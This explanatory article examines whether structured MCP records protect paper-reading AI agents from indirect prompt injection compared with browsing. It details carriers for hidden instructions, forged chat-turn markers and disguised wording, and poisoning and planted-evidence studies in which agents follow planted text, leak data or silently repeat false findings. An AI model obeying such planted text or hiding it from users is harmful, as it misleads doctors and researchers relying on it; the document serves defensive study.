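# Does the Model Context Protocol make AI agents that read open-access papers safer than web and PDF browsing?

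## What are the two ways for an agent to read a paper?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. The tools are ordinary software that might search a database, open a web page or send an email. People increasingly use agents to find and summarise scientific papers, which an agent can read in two ways. It can browse web pages and PDF files, much as a person would, or it can call a tool that returns a structured record of the paper, with separate fields for the title, authors and abstract. Many such tools connect to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

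The difference matters for security because almost anyone can publish a paper openly, and a paper can contain instructions for AI agents, such as to recommend a drug or leave out a rival study. A browsing agent reads whatever is on the web page and in the PDF. A structured record usually contains less text, so a developer might reasonably expect it to contain fewer planted instructions, or even none.

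### How a paper's text gets into the model

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the application, not the model, runs the tools. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request containing a tool's name and some arguments. The application runs the tool, puts the output in a block labelled as a tool result, and sends the conversation back to the model with that block at the end. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer or stops for some other reason. After a few rounds, a literature agent's input is mostly text written by strangers, because it includes everything the tools have returned as well as the user's question and the model's earlier requests.

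The label on the block doesn't isolate its contents, because a language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with instructions and data in the same stream. Chrome for Developers (2026) gives this as the reason agents are open to attack. Its guidance for websites that offer tools to agents in the browser advises developers to mark any tool that returns outside content as untrusted. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides the input as most developers would like. It treats the prompt as trusted, because the system's designer wrote it, and the data as untrusted, because it comes from outside. The untrusted data includes website HTML and the results of tool calls.

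Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material an agent will read, with the aim of making the agent follow them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker has no access to the system and writes something it will later read, instead of typing the instructions into the chat. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview.

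Greshake and colleagues showed that this worked on real products of the time. Microsoft's Edge browser had a chat sidebar that could read the open page, and text on the page that the user couldn't see was enough to change the model's behaviour. The possible harms they list include theft of personal data and self-spreading emails. The most relevant ones for a literature agent are a wrong summary, a source left out, or extra searches for evidence that supports the planted claim. A user is unlikely to notice these because the answer still sounds confident and includes citations.

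### One request, two routes

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to "summarise the evidence on drug X".

To read a paper by browsing, an agent queries a search engine, picks some results, opens each paper as a web page or PDF, extracts the text and puts large chunks of it into the model's input. *DeepXiv-SDK* (Qian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common workflow. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* is one implementation. The model picks an address, and Anthropic's servers retrieve the full text, extracting it automatically if the file is a PDF. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research PDF about 125,000, so an attacker could hide an extra sentence in a lot of other text. A newer version lets the model write code that filters the fetched text first, so the whole file doesn't have to enter the model's input.

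When the agent browses for a paper, it reads the search engine's snippets and then the publisher's page, with its menus, related articles and perhaps advertisements, before it reaches the PDF. Links on each page can also lead it to other pages. Anthropic's tool refuses addresses that the model has made up, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. But it accepts addresses from earlier search and fetch results, which may include links an attacker has chosen. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool where the agent handles both untrusted text and sensitive data.

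The MCP route starts with a tool call instead of a search page. MCP is an open standard that lets programs offer tools and data to AI agents through messages in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client inside the agent's application calls them and passes the results to the model. MCP is now widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the MCP developer kits and more than 950 servers in Anthropic's own directory.

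One of the listed servers covers the biomedical literature. Anthropic's *PubMed* page lists seven tools, including ones that search articles, return an article's metadata, and fetch the full text if the PubMed Central archive has it. For drug X, the agent would search, read the metadata and abstracts of the results, and fetch the full text of a few, all without opening a publisher's page.

An agent using MCP still sees text from the same papers, as *DeepXiv-SDK* shows. The service covers the preprint archive arXiv and offers its records through MCP and other interfaces. For each paper, it collects the official metadata and the HTML version, or the PDF if there is no HTML. Software converts the file to plain marked-up text, finds the headings, splits the text into sections and stores everything in JSON with a fixed set of fields. A small language model then writes a short summary of the paper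 and of each section. The agent therefore receives the output of someone else's software, which has already processed the web page or PDF.

Qian and colleagues built this service for efficiency. On 47 complex research questions, agents using it gave better answers, with fewer tokens and in less time, than agents that searched Google and read full pages. These results don't show whether the service makes agents safer from hostile text. An agent can also use both routes. When a task needs the original paper, the service returns a link, which an agent with a browser can follow.

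### What an attack surface is

Security engineers compare designs like these by their attack surface: all the points at which an attacker can put data into a system, get data out of it or trigger its functions. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a measure. They divide the surface into three sets:

- $M$, the methods (pieces of the program) through which data enters or leaves;
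- $C$, the channels, such as network connections, by which an outsider reaches the system;
- $I$, the untrusted data items, meaning stored things like files or database records that both the system and the attacker can touch.

Simply counting the members of each set would mislead, because a method that runs with full administrator rights is worth more to an attacker than one that runs with few. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each item a weight $r$, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. The measure is the triple

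$$\Big\langle \sum_{m \in M} r(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} r(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} r(d) \Big\rangle.$$

They estimate damage potential from a method's privileges, a channel's protocol and a data item's type. Type matters because it restricts what an attacker can send. For example, a file can hold executable code, but a Windows registry entry can't. In a paper's record, the nearest equivalent to this restriction would be a field that accepts only a date.

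For the agent reading about drug X, $M$ includes the page fetcher or the MCP search tool, $C$ includes the connections to websites or to the MCP server, and $I$ includes the papers. Manadhata and colleagues count a method as an entry point if it calls another system and receives data back, so an MCP tool call is an entry point. It is also an exit point because its arguments go to whoever runs the server. MCP can therefore reduce the agent's attack surface but can't eliminate it.

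If depositing a paper in a database takes ten minutes, that one database may carry more weight than a great many websites, because an attacker has to work to push an obscure website up the search rankings before the agent will see it. Counting sources can therefore overstate MCP's advantage, even though a browsing agent can reach millions of sites and an MCP agent perhaps one database.

In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) restrict the attack surface measure to comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two programs that do the same job. Two literature agents would qualify. Manadhata and Wing add that a large surface probably lets an attacker exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and more damage, but doesn't imply that there are many. The formula also has no term for whether a language model will follow a planted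 instruction after reading it.

### Ways in, odds and harm

That missing term is a good reason to consider three quantities separately: how many ways an attack can reach the agent, how likely it is to work once its text has arrived, and how much harm it does if it works. Changing the route can change one of these without changing the others.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best large measurement of how often these attacks succeed. In a public competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, nearly all from the 2025 generation, across 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the tool-based scenarios, the planted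 text was in ordinary fields of the tool's result, such as "message" or "review", so a structured result did not guarantee safety.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But each attempt was a new text, so a rate of half a percent means that roughly one text in two hundred worked. Someone who has found a text that works can publish it once and wait for many agents to read it.

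Harm depends on what else the agent can do, not on whether the paper arrives as a PDF or as JSON. David C's rule is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has. If the agent can only read papers and write a summary, the worst outcome is a bad summary, which is still serious when the subject is a drug. If it can also use the doctor's mailbox, the worst outcome includes leaked patient data.

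### Who could plant the text

An attack is easiest for the paper's author, who writes the title, abstract, body and file metadata and so doesn't need to break into anything.

Someone other than the author could alter a hosted copy of a paper by breaking into a repository, or post a changed PDF on another site. The original stays unchanged, but an agent that fetches the altered copy reads something the author never wrote.

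A website's operator controls all the content around the paper, and advertisers control some of that content. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues placed some of their planted text in sidebars and adverts.

The MCP route adds another party, the operator of the MCP server. The security company Trail of Bits warns that a malicious server can embed instructions in its tool descriptions or responses. An honest operator also affects what the agent reads, because its software selects which parts of a paper go into the record and sometimes adds text that was never in the paper, such as the machine-written summaries in *DeepXiv-SDK*.

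### Why open deposit matters

Authors come first on that list because becoming one is easy. A preprint is a paper that its authors post without waiting for peer review, and many repositories accept work from anyone with an account. Zenodo, a general repository based at the physics laboratory CERN, is typical. OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, advertises depositing there as a three-step process, and every upload gets a DOI, the permanent identifier that journal articles also have. Zenodo's help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes, for instance, entries that consist only of an abstract and material from journals that fake their peer review. Neither rule would exclude a complete, normal-looking paper with one sentence added, so what Manadhata and colleagues call effort is close to zero.

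Other services can also collect copies of deposited papers. According to *About Zenodo*, all of the repository's metadata is free to reuse and its open content is available through open programming interfaces. Europe PMC, a large life-science database, is built on this kind of collecting. Invest in Open Infrastructure reports in its *Europe PMC* entry that the database has more than 48 million abstracts and 12 million full texts, and Information Today reports that it indexes preprints from 32 servers. One of them, Preprints.org, announced in *Better visibility for preprints* that everything posted there can be found through Europe PMC.

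An attacker can therefore post a paper once, on the most permissive server, and later have it appear in a database that looks much more selective. An MCP tool's exposure to such papers depends heavily on the database it uses. PubMed takes in far fewer preprints than Europe PMC. According to Information Today, it includes only recent preprints of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and only from arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv.

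### A paper with four plants

This invented example follows planted text along both routes. An author who wants drug X to look good posts a preprint on an open server, reporting a small trial of the drug. The author has planted four things in the preprint.

- White text: a line in the PDF, in white letters on the white page, with an instruction to AI systems to describe the drug as effective. A person sees a blank space.
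- File metadata: a similar instruction in the PDF's keywords field, which doesn't show on the page at all.
- The abstract: an instruction in plain sight, worded so that a hurried reader takes it for an odd remark.
- A false result: a table with a benefit that the trial never found. It contains no instruction to anybody.

The white text, the metadata and the sentence in the abstract are all indirect prompt injection. Whether they reach the model through MCP depends on which parts of the file the conversion software keeps. The false result is ordinary misinformation. Because it is part of the paper's content, a faithful record has to include it, and a model that repeats it is doing what the user asked.

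A false result can spread even when the paper contains no instructions aimed at an AI. Early in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a real and rather rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. The preprints thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated outright that the whole paper was made up, but some human scientists still cited them.

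## How are instructions hidden in papers, and do models follow them?

A PDF stores the words on a page separately from the directions for drawing them, so it can contain words that a reader never sees. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes each page as a list of drawing commands. Each piece of text has characters, an appearance (such as its font and size) and a position on the page. A PDF viewer needs all three, but software that extracts text for a language model needs only the characters and enough of the positions to work out the reading order. An author can therefore make a sentence invisible by changing its colour, size or position, and the software will usually still extract it.

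Articles in HTML, the format of web pages, can also contain text that an agent reads but a person doesn't see. A browser applies style rules and displays only some of the page's source code, while an agent's software may read the source directly.

The part of a file or page that holds a planted instruction is called its carrier. These are the main ones:

| Carrier | What a person sees | What a machine reads |
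|---|---|---|
| **In a PDF** | | |
| Text in the background colour | Blank space | Ordinary text |
| Tiny type | Nothing, or a speck | Ordinary text, since size doesn't affect the characters |
| Text positioned off the page | Nothing | Ordinary text, unless the software checks the page's edges |
| Text underneath another layer | Only the top layer | Both layers |
| Altered font table | One set of words | A different set of words |
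| Metadata | Nothing on the page; the text is in the file's properties | The title, author and keywords fields, if the software opens them |
| Annotations | A small icon or a note, or nothing if the author has hidden it | The text of the note, if the software extracts annotations |
| **In article HTML** | | |
| Comments in the source code | Nothing | The comment, if the agent receives the raw source |
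| Hidden elements | Nothing, because a style rule switches them off | Ordinary text, unless the software applies the style rules |
| Alt text (a written description of an image) | Usually only the image | The description, often mixed in with the article's text |

In *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) list white text, tiny fonts, off-page text and overlapping layers among the ways a paper's author can hide instructions. *When AI reviews science* (2026) adds images and hyperlinks.

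A font includes a table that links each character code to a drawn shape. If an attacker changes the links, the file can store one sentence while the screen shows another. The page still looks normal, with no suspicious blank space. For this method, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025), a paper on malicious fonts in material that language models read.

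Hidden text has to reach the model as well as escape human notice. According to Ma and colleagues, a typical chatbot extracts the text from an uploaded PDF, removes repeated passages, headers and watermarks, and cuts off the end of very long documents. It then splits the rest into chunks and gives the model only those that best match the user's question. An instruction on the last page of a long paper might be cut, or end up in a chunk that the model never receives. Converting a paper into a JSON record can also remove some of the parts of a paper that carry hidden instructions. Other systems give the model images of the pages, where white text is about as invisible to the model as it is to a person.

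### The 2025 discovery on arXiv

In the summer of 2025, journalists found 17 preprints on arXiv with hidden instructions to AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea, according to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025). Most of the papers were in computer science, and the instructions were one to three sentences long, in white text or extremely small type, according to a passage from the article reproduced in security writer Bruce Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025). A reader can easily expose white text by selecting the blank area with the cursor, as a screen recording in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows.

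Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the practice. Some people see these instructions as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by having a chatbot write their reviews, although an instruction to give only praise would also benefit the author.

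The true number could be much higher. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that Lin found the papers by searching for phrases such as "positive review". That search would miss instructions in different words, including one to recommend drug X, as well as disguised instructions. Collu and colleagues disguised one of their own by splitting keywords with hyphens and swapping some letters for Cyrillic lookalikes. OpenAI's GPT-4o still followed it in 79% of trials, compared with 93% for the undisguised version. The count of 18 papers also covers only one archive; *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies the wider web.

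### Conferences that plant instructions themselves

Some conference organisers have since adopted the same trick to catch reviewers who use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest known case, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of ICML's two policies banned reviewers from using language models at all, and the other allowed limited uses, such as understanding the paper or polishing the review. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy.

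The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases had almost certainly come from a model that had read the PDF. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had spotted the instruction and was simply mentioning it.

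The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written using a language model by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use one. Many of these reviewers were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, so ICML rejected 497 papers. According to its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML may also give other conferences and journals, on request, the names of people who break its ethics rules.

These figures don't measure how often models obey hidden text, since nobody knows how many reviewers used a model without getting caught. The organisers got better evidence by testing the method on leading models shortly before the submission deadline. Most followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the rate depended partly on which method the model used to read the PDF. They also admit that the hidden instruction is easy to get around, especially since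 the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

Ma and colleagues built a more robust version for conference organisers. They put the hidden text inside the page's existing drawing commands, which makes it harder for cleaning software to separate it from the paper. In tests on seven chatbot set-ups with papers from 12 venues, the method worked 76% of the time when the instruction was to refuse the review or warn the user, and 84% when it was to include a particular marker in the review. Commercial chatbots in 2026 can therefore still read and follow hidden text in a paper.

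### Why some instructions work and others don't

The instructions on arXiv probably had very little effect. Collu and colleagues planted five of them, each in two papers that a major AI conference had rejected, and asked GPT-4o for reviews, using four different review requests and repeating each test ten times. The hidden instructions had no measurable effect on the scores. When the researchers asked, GPT-4o could confirm that a hidden instruction was there, so it had extracted the text but not acted on it.

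Collu and colleagues then wrote their own instructions, which aimed to raise the paper's score, leave a trace in the review that would prove a model had written it, or stop the model from reviewing the paper. The main experiment used 26 rejected papers and GPT-4o, and smaller ones used two papers and other models. The table gives the results for the more effective instruction for each aim.

| Model | Papers | Average score without an instruction (out of 10) | Average score with one | Left a trace | Blocked the review |
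|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 78% | 100% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100% |

These worked better partly because of their wording. The arXiv instructions typically tried to cancel the user's request, or to forbid any criticism when the user had asked for weaknesses. Collu and colleagues phrased theirs as extra preferences from the person who wanted the review, so the model could follow them and still write it.

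Collu and colleagues also put a forged marker in front of each hidden instruction. Chat systems use special strings of characters to separate the user's messages from other text, and the forged marker copied the one that opens a user's turn. With the marker, the instruction to leave a trace worked at least 90% of the time on two test papers. Without it, that instruction worked 5% of the time or less, while the instruction to block the review still worked in at least 80% of trials. Putting one weak instruction on every page instead of only the first raised its success rate from 5% to 80% on one of the papers.

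An attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the right marker for the model. Collu and colleagues had to guess at the markers for Gemini, which may be why Gemini did better. They tried dozens of markers on Claude without success before they rewrote the instruction.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple hidden instructions pushed acceptance rates as high as 100%. But many of the models in that study recommended accepting more than 95% of papers anyway, so the 100% rate isn't strong evidence that the hidden text had much effect. GPT-4o also scored papers highly in Collu and colleagues' tests, giving rejected papers about eight out of ten.

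### Newer models resist crude instructions

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, compared more models and more types of attack. They collected 170 real conference submissions and 30 blank templates, and adapted 15 attack strategies to peer review. Some strategies disguised the instruction with odd spellings or symbols, some presented it as part of another job, such as testing the review software, and some invented endorsements from experts. Thirteen models scored the documents on seven criteria, for a total out of 35. The eight open models, which anyone can download and run, scored all 200 documents, while the five commercial models scored a sample of 50 to save money.

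Several open models did very badly. The best strategy against Mistral Small changed the model's decision in 86% of cases, and another raised its average score by almost 14 points. Google's Gemma 3 was about as weak. Size didn't explain the differences, because Qwen 3, whose results hardly changed under most strategies, is similar in size to Gemma 3.

The commercial models were much harder to fool. None of the 15 strategies increased the number of papers that GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini accepted. Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptance rate never rose by more than 2%, which is one paper in a sample of 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the five, with an increase of 13% under one strategy. Invented endorsements often lowered the score.

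The study is weaker evidence about hidden text than its title suggests. Sahoo and colleagues write that they put each instruction in white, one-point type on the last page and then converted the PDF to plain marked-up text. Their diagram, however, shows the instruction being added after the conversion. If the diagram is right, the experiment shows how models respond to the words, but not whether the words survive conversion.

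The required output format didn't protect the weaker models either. Every model had to return its review as JSON with a fixed set of fields, and the manipulated models entered inflated scores in the correct fields.

The most recent large grading study is *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the Wharton School. The researchers ran about 40,000 trials on 72 student essays and 72 professional research papers. A model graded each one out of ten, either unaltered or with an added instruction to award full marks. The instruction was a single sentence or a long, bossy paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end.

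GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, raised its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro raised theirs by an average of only 2.6 points. Most of the larger increases came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores rose by more than ten points when the long paragraph was at the beginning or middle of a paper. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was most vulnerable to instructions at the end.

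The models almost never told the user about the attack, even when they resisted it. The three newer models mentioned the planted instruction in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was barely affected, did so in 0.1%. A doctor using a resistant model would get a sound summary of the evidence on drug X but would probably not learn that one of the papers contained an instruction meant to manipulate the model.

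The newest models in the Wharton study mostly ignored planted instructions, whereas leading models followed ICML's more than 80% of the time. The likeliest explanation is that the instructions asked for very different things. Wharton's blatantly told models to award full marks regardless of quality, which conflicts with the job of grading. ICML's only asked for two harmless phrases to be included in a review. If this explanation is right, a good model would probably ignore an instruction to call drug X a miracle cure, but might well follow a modest request to mention a particular trial or use a particular description of the drug.

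Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple, fixed instructions, and warn that more sophisticated attacks could work better. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the instruction based on how the target responds. They repeatedly improved an instruction against a simulated reviewer. Both the improved instructions and the fixed ones they also tested often got full scores from models that were among the best at the time. An author can refine an instruction in the same way with any public chatbot before posting a paper.

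### When the agent finds the papers itself

Most of this evidence is about reviewing and grading, where the attacker wants a higher score. A literature agent differs in some ways that raise the risk and others that lower it.

A reviewer gives the model one paper, so the model is certain to see the attacker's text. An agent chooses what to read from search results, so the attacker's paper has to appear there first, and the agent then reads it alongside other papers that may contradict it. A reviewing model also always outputs a score, so the attacker only needs to raise it. Making an agent send an email or open a website is harder if the user never asked for anything similar. This may partly explain why success rates were all below 10% in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where attackers had to trigger specific actions.

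On the other hand, the agent does more with what it reads. A planted sentence can change its next search and therefore which other papers it finds. If it has tools that send messages, run code or order materials, a successful attack can do damage that a manipulated review score couldn't. For a research agent, "the corpus is the input" (*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, 2026), so it can't avoid the danger by refusing to read strangers' text.

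Few studies have tested such agents directly. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) found almost no formal benchmarks for data poisoning in scientific fields. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of agents and AI search systems, none of which tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

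The best-known early test is by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They built a database of more than 10,000 documents containing chemical recipes and added one malicious document, in which they claimed to give the best method for making a certain chemical. When they asked PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, for the best method, it retrieved the malicious document in all 100 trials. They also placed a malicious paper in the database of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent. When a user asked how to make a medicine, ChemCrow returned a procedure for a highly toxic substance instead, and its safeguards didn't catch the switch.

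The PaperQA result is less general than its score of 100 out of 100 suggests. The question was about the "best" method, and the planted document described its method as the best, which gave it a large advantage in the search. Neither chemistry test depended on invisible text. The attackers mostly put false content in a normal-looking document, like the false trial result in the drug X preprint.

Li and colleagues also attacked agents that browse the web. Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave away private data in all ten trials when it reached a malicious site through a Reddit post, but in none of the ten trials when the researchers sent it straight to the same site. They conclude that agents trust well-known platforms. A respected paper archive could give an attacker the same credibility, although the researchers didn't test this, and the agents they used are now almost two years old.

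### Attacks without any instructions

Several later studies misled agents without hidden instructions. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test system that sits between an agent and its tools, alters what the tools return, and can run as an MCP server. In one set of tests, agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true. They were wrong 7.9% of the time without interference. When one of the ten passages was false, they were wrong in 40.2% of the cases where they gave a verdict. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled them more often than formal, academic-sounding ones.

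In another set of tests, agents followed references through a network of 9,878 real papers to which Zhan and colleagues had added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. GPT-4o entered the circle in about 95% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 25%. An agent in the circle wastes its limited tool calls, even if it rejects the fake papers' claims. All five models in this study are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

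Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested newer agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each of several topics, such as hiring discrimination or the safety of self-driving cars, they took a genuine dataset, altered it to support a false conclusion, and wrote a misleading description. They then placed it on a platform such as GitHub or Kaggle, where the agents could find it through the platform's programming interface. The copies were private, to avoid spreading misinformation, but looked public to the agents. The researchers asked each agent to research a topic, but did not mention any dataset.

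The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of the 450 runs. In just under 50%, the final report presented the false finding with no warning or caveat. The rate was 62% for Gemini, 55% for Claude and 31% for Codex. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Sometimes they criticised the methods of the genuine dataset while accepting the altered one. More critical prompts from the user lowered the attack's success rate but didn't help the agents recognise the manipulation.

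These were datasets, not papers, but the attacker needed only an account on an open platform and the ability to write a plausible description, both of which a preprint author already has. Models have clearly become better at resisting planted instructions, but the results suggest that this doesn't help them resist planted evidence.

Luo and colleagues gave agents an offline collection of web pages about invented products and asked them to research which product was best. One product was clearly the best, and without an attack the agents picked it every time. When an attacker added three pages that praised a worse product and ended with an instruction to AI assistants to recommend it, the agents chose that product in 5% of runs with many honest pages and 1% of runs with few. Neither rate was significantly different from zero.

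The attack that worked used three pages and contained no instructions. One page was an ordinary buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but mentioned an invented quality measure, which it described as important and often overlooked. The other two pages covered the measure and included test results in which the attacker's product did extremely well. After reading the guide, the agents often searched for the measure and found the attacker's results. They recommended the attacker's product in 16% of runs when there were many honest pages and 28% when there were few.

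Luo and colleagues tested three Chinese models on shopping questions, so the percentages may not carry over to medicine. But scientists often introduce new measures, and a preprint could propose a new measure of recovery on which drug X scores well. Software that looks for hidden instructions would not flag the preprint.

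## Does the reason structure stops SQL injection hold for language models?

Many developers expect a structured record to be safer than a web page because structure solved a similar problem in databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a query into a box meant for ordinary data, such as a name. According to David C, these attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. They are now rare on websites because years of breaches pushed developers to adopt a reliable fix, which is to send the query and the data separately. A JSON record of a paper, with its named fields, looks like the same fix.

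### An author search, written two ways

Suppose a paper archive has a search box for authors' names, and the search should return only papers that are already public. A careless programmer might build the query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT title FROM papers WHERE status = 'public' AND author = '" + name + "'"
```

If a user types Lee, the database receives this:

```
SELECT title FROM papers WHERE status = 'public' AND author = 'Lee'
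```

The database has to work out the grammar of the query from that one string, and it relies on the quotation marks to find where the name starts and ends. A user searching for O'Brien would break the query by accident, because the apostrophe ends the name early. An attacker can do the same thing on purpose by typing `Lee' OR status = 'embargoed`. The database then receives this:

```
SELECT title FROM papers WHERE status = 'public' AND author = 'Lee' OR status = 'embargoed'
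```

This is a valid query with a different meaning. It returns Lee's public papers and every embargoed paper in the archive.

In a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, the programmer puts a placeholder where the name should go:

```
SELECT title FROM papers WHERE status = 'public' AND author = ?
```

HackerDNA's *SQL Injection Prevention* explains that the database receives the query's structure first and the values afterwards. By the time the name arrives, the database has already parsed the query as two conditions joined by AND, with one gap for a value. It therefore searches for an author literally named `Lee' OR status = 'embargoed` and finds nobody. The search for O'Brien now works too.

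This protection doesn't depend on detecting whether the name looks suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. But GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) notes that some parts of a query can't be parameterised. A placeholder can hold a value but not, for instance, the name of the column to sort by, so the programmer has to check the column name against a list of allowed ones.

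*StruQ*, a paper about protecting language models (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), traces the family of attacks that includes SQL injection back to payphones. The phone network used a 2600 Hz tone to signal that a caller had hung up, and sent it over the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so callers could use it to get free calls. Phone companies eventually fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

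### Scripts in web pages

Cross-site scripting is a similar attack on web pages. A web page reaches the browser as a single string that mixes text with markup, and some markup makes the browser run a script. If an archive copies abstracts straight into its pages, an author can put a script in an abstract, and the browser of anyone who opens the page will run it with the archive's privileges. The script might read the visitor's account details.

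The main defence is to encode the text for the place where it will appear. HTML markup starts with a less-than sign, which is also common in abstracts, as in "p < 0.05". The archive's software replaces the sign with a code that means "display a less-than sign here", so the browser shows it but doesn't treat it as markup. Text inside a link address or a script needs different replacements, because other characters have special meanings there.

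A site can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists where scripts may come from. A strict policy makes the browser refuse any script written directly into the page, so a script that gets past the encoding still doesn't run. The browser enforces this without working out what the script is for.

### Accepting only what fits a grammar

Around 2011, Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and other researchers turned the idea behind these fixes into a general principle they called language-theoretic security. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language with an exact grammar. Before using an input, a program should check that the whole input fits the grammar, and reject it if it doesn't.

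They also recommend simple grammars. If a grammar is complicated enough, no program can reliably decide whether an input fits it. Two programs are also more likely to read a complicated format differently, as happens with a PDF that has an altered font table.

JSON does well by this standard, because its grammar fits on a single page. A record of the drug X preprint might look like this:

```
{"year": 2026, "peer_reviewed": false, "abstract": "We gave drug X to 40 patients ..."}
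```

The author might try to end the abstract early with a quotation mark and add a second "peer_reviewed" field with the value true. But software that writes JSON correctly puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the abstract. Software that reads the JSON then treats the whole abstract as one string, so the author can't add a field or change another one. This benefits any ordinary program that uses the record, such as one that filters out papers without peer review.

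### Valid data can do harm later

In what web developers call second-order injection, one program stores hostile text safely, and a different program later treats it as code. Suppose an author registers at the archive under a name containing a fragment of SQL. The registration page uses a parameterised query, so the database stores the name as harmless text. Later, another programmer writes a report that reads names from the database and joins them into a new query, and the database runs the fragment as code. *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* gives a similar example with a username, and tells developers to parameterise even the data from their own database.

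The text can also come from another company's service. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included this problem in its 2023 list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The entry, *Unsafe Consumption of APIs*, warns that developers tend to trust data from other companies' APIs more than user input, especially when those companies are well known. In one of its scenarios, an attacker stores SQL in a business listing on an outside service, and the victim's database runs it after the victim's system fetches the listing. A guide to the same risk, *Unsafe consumption of APIs*, advises developers to filter incoming data wherever it comes from.

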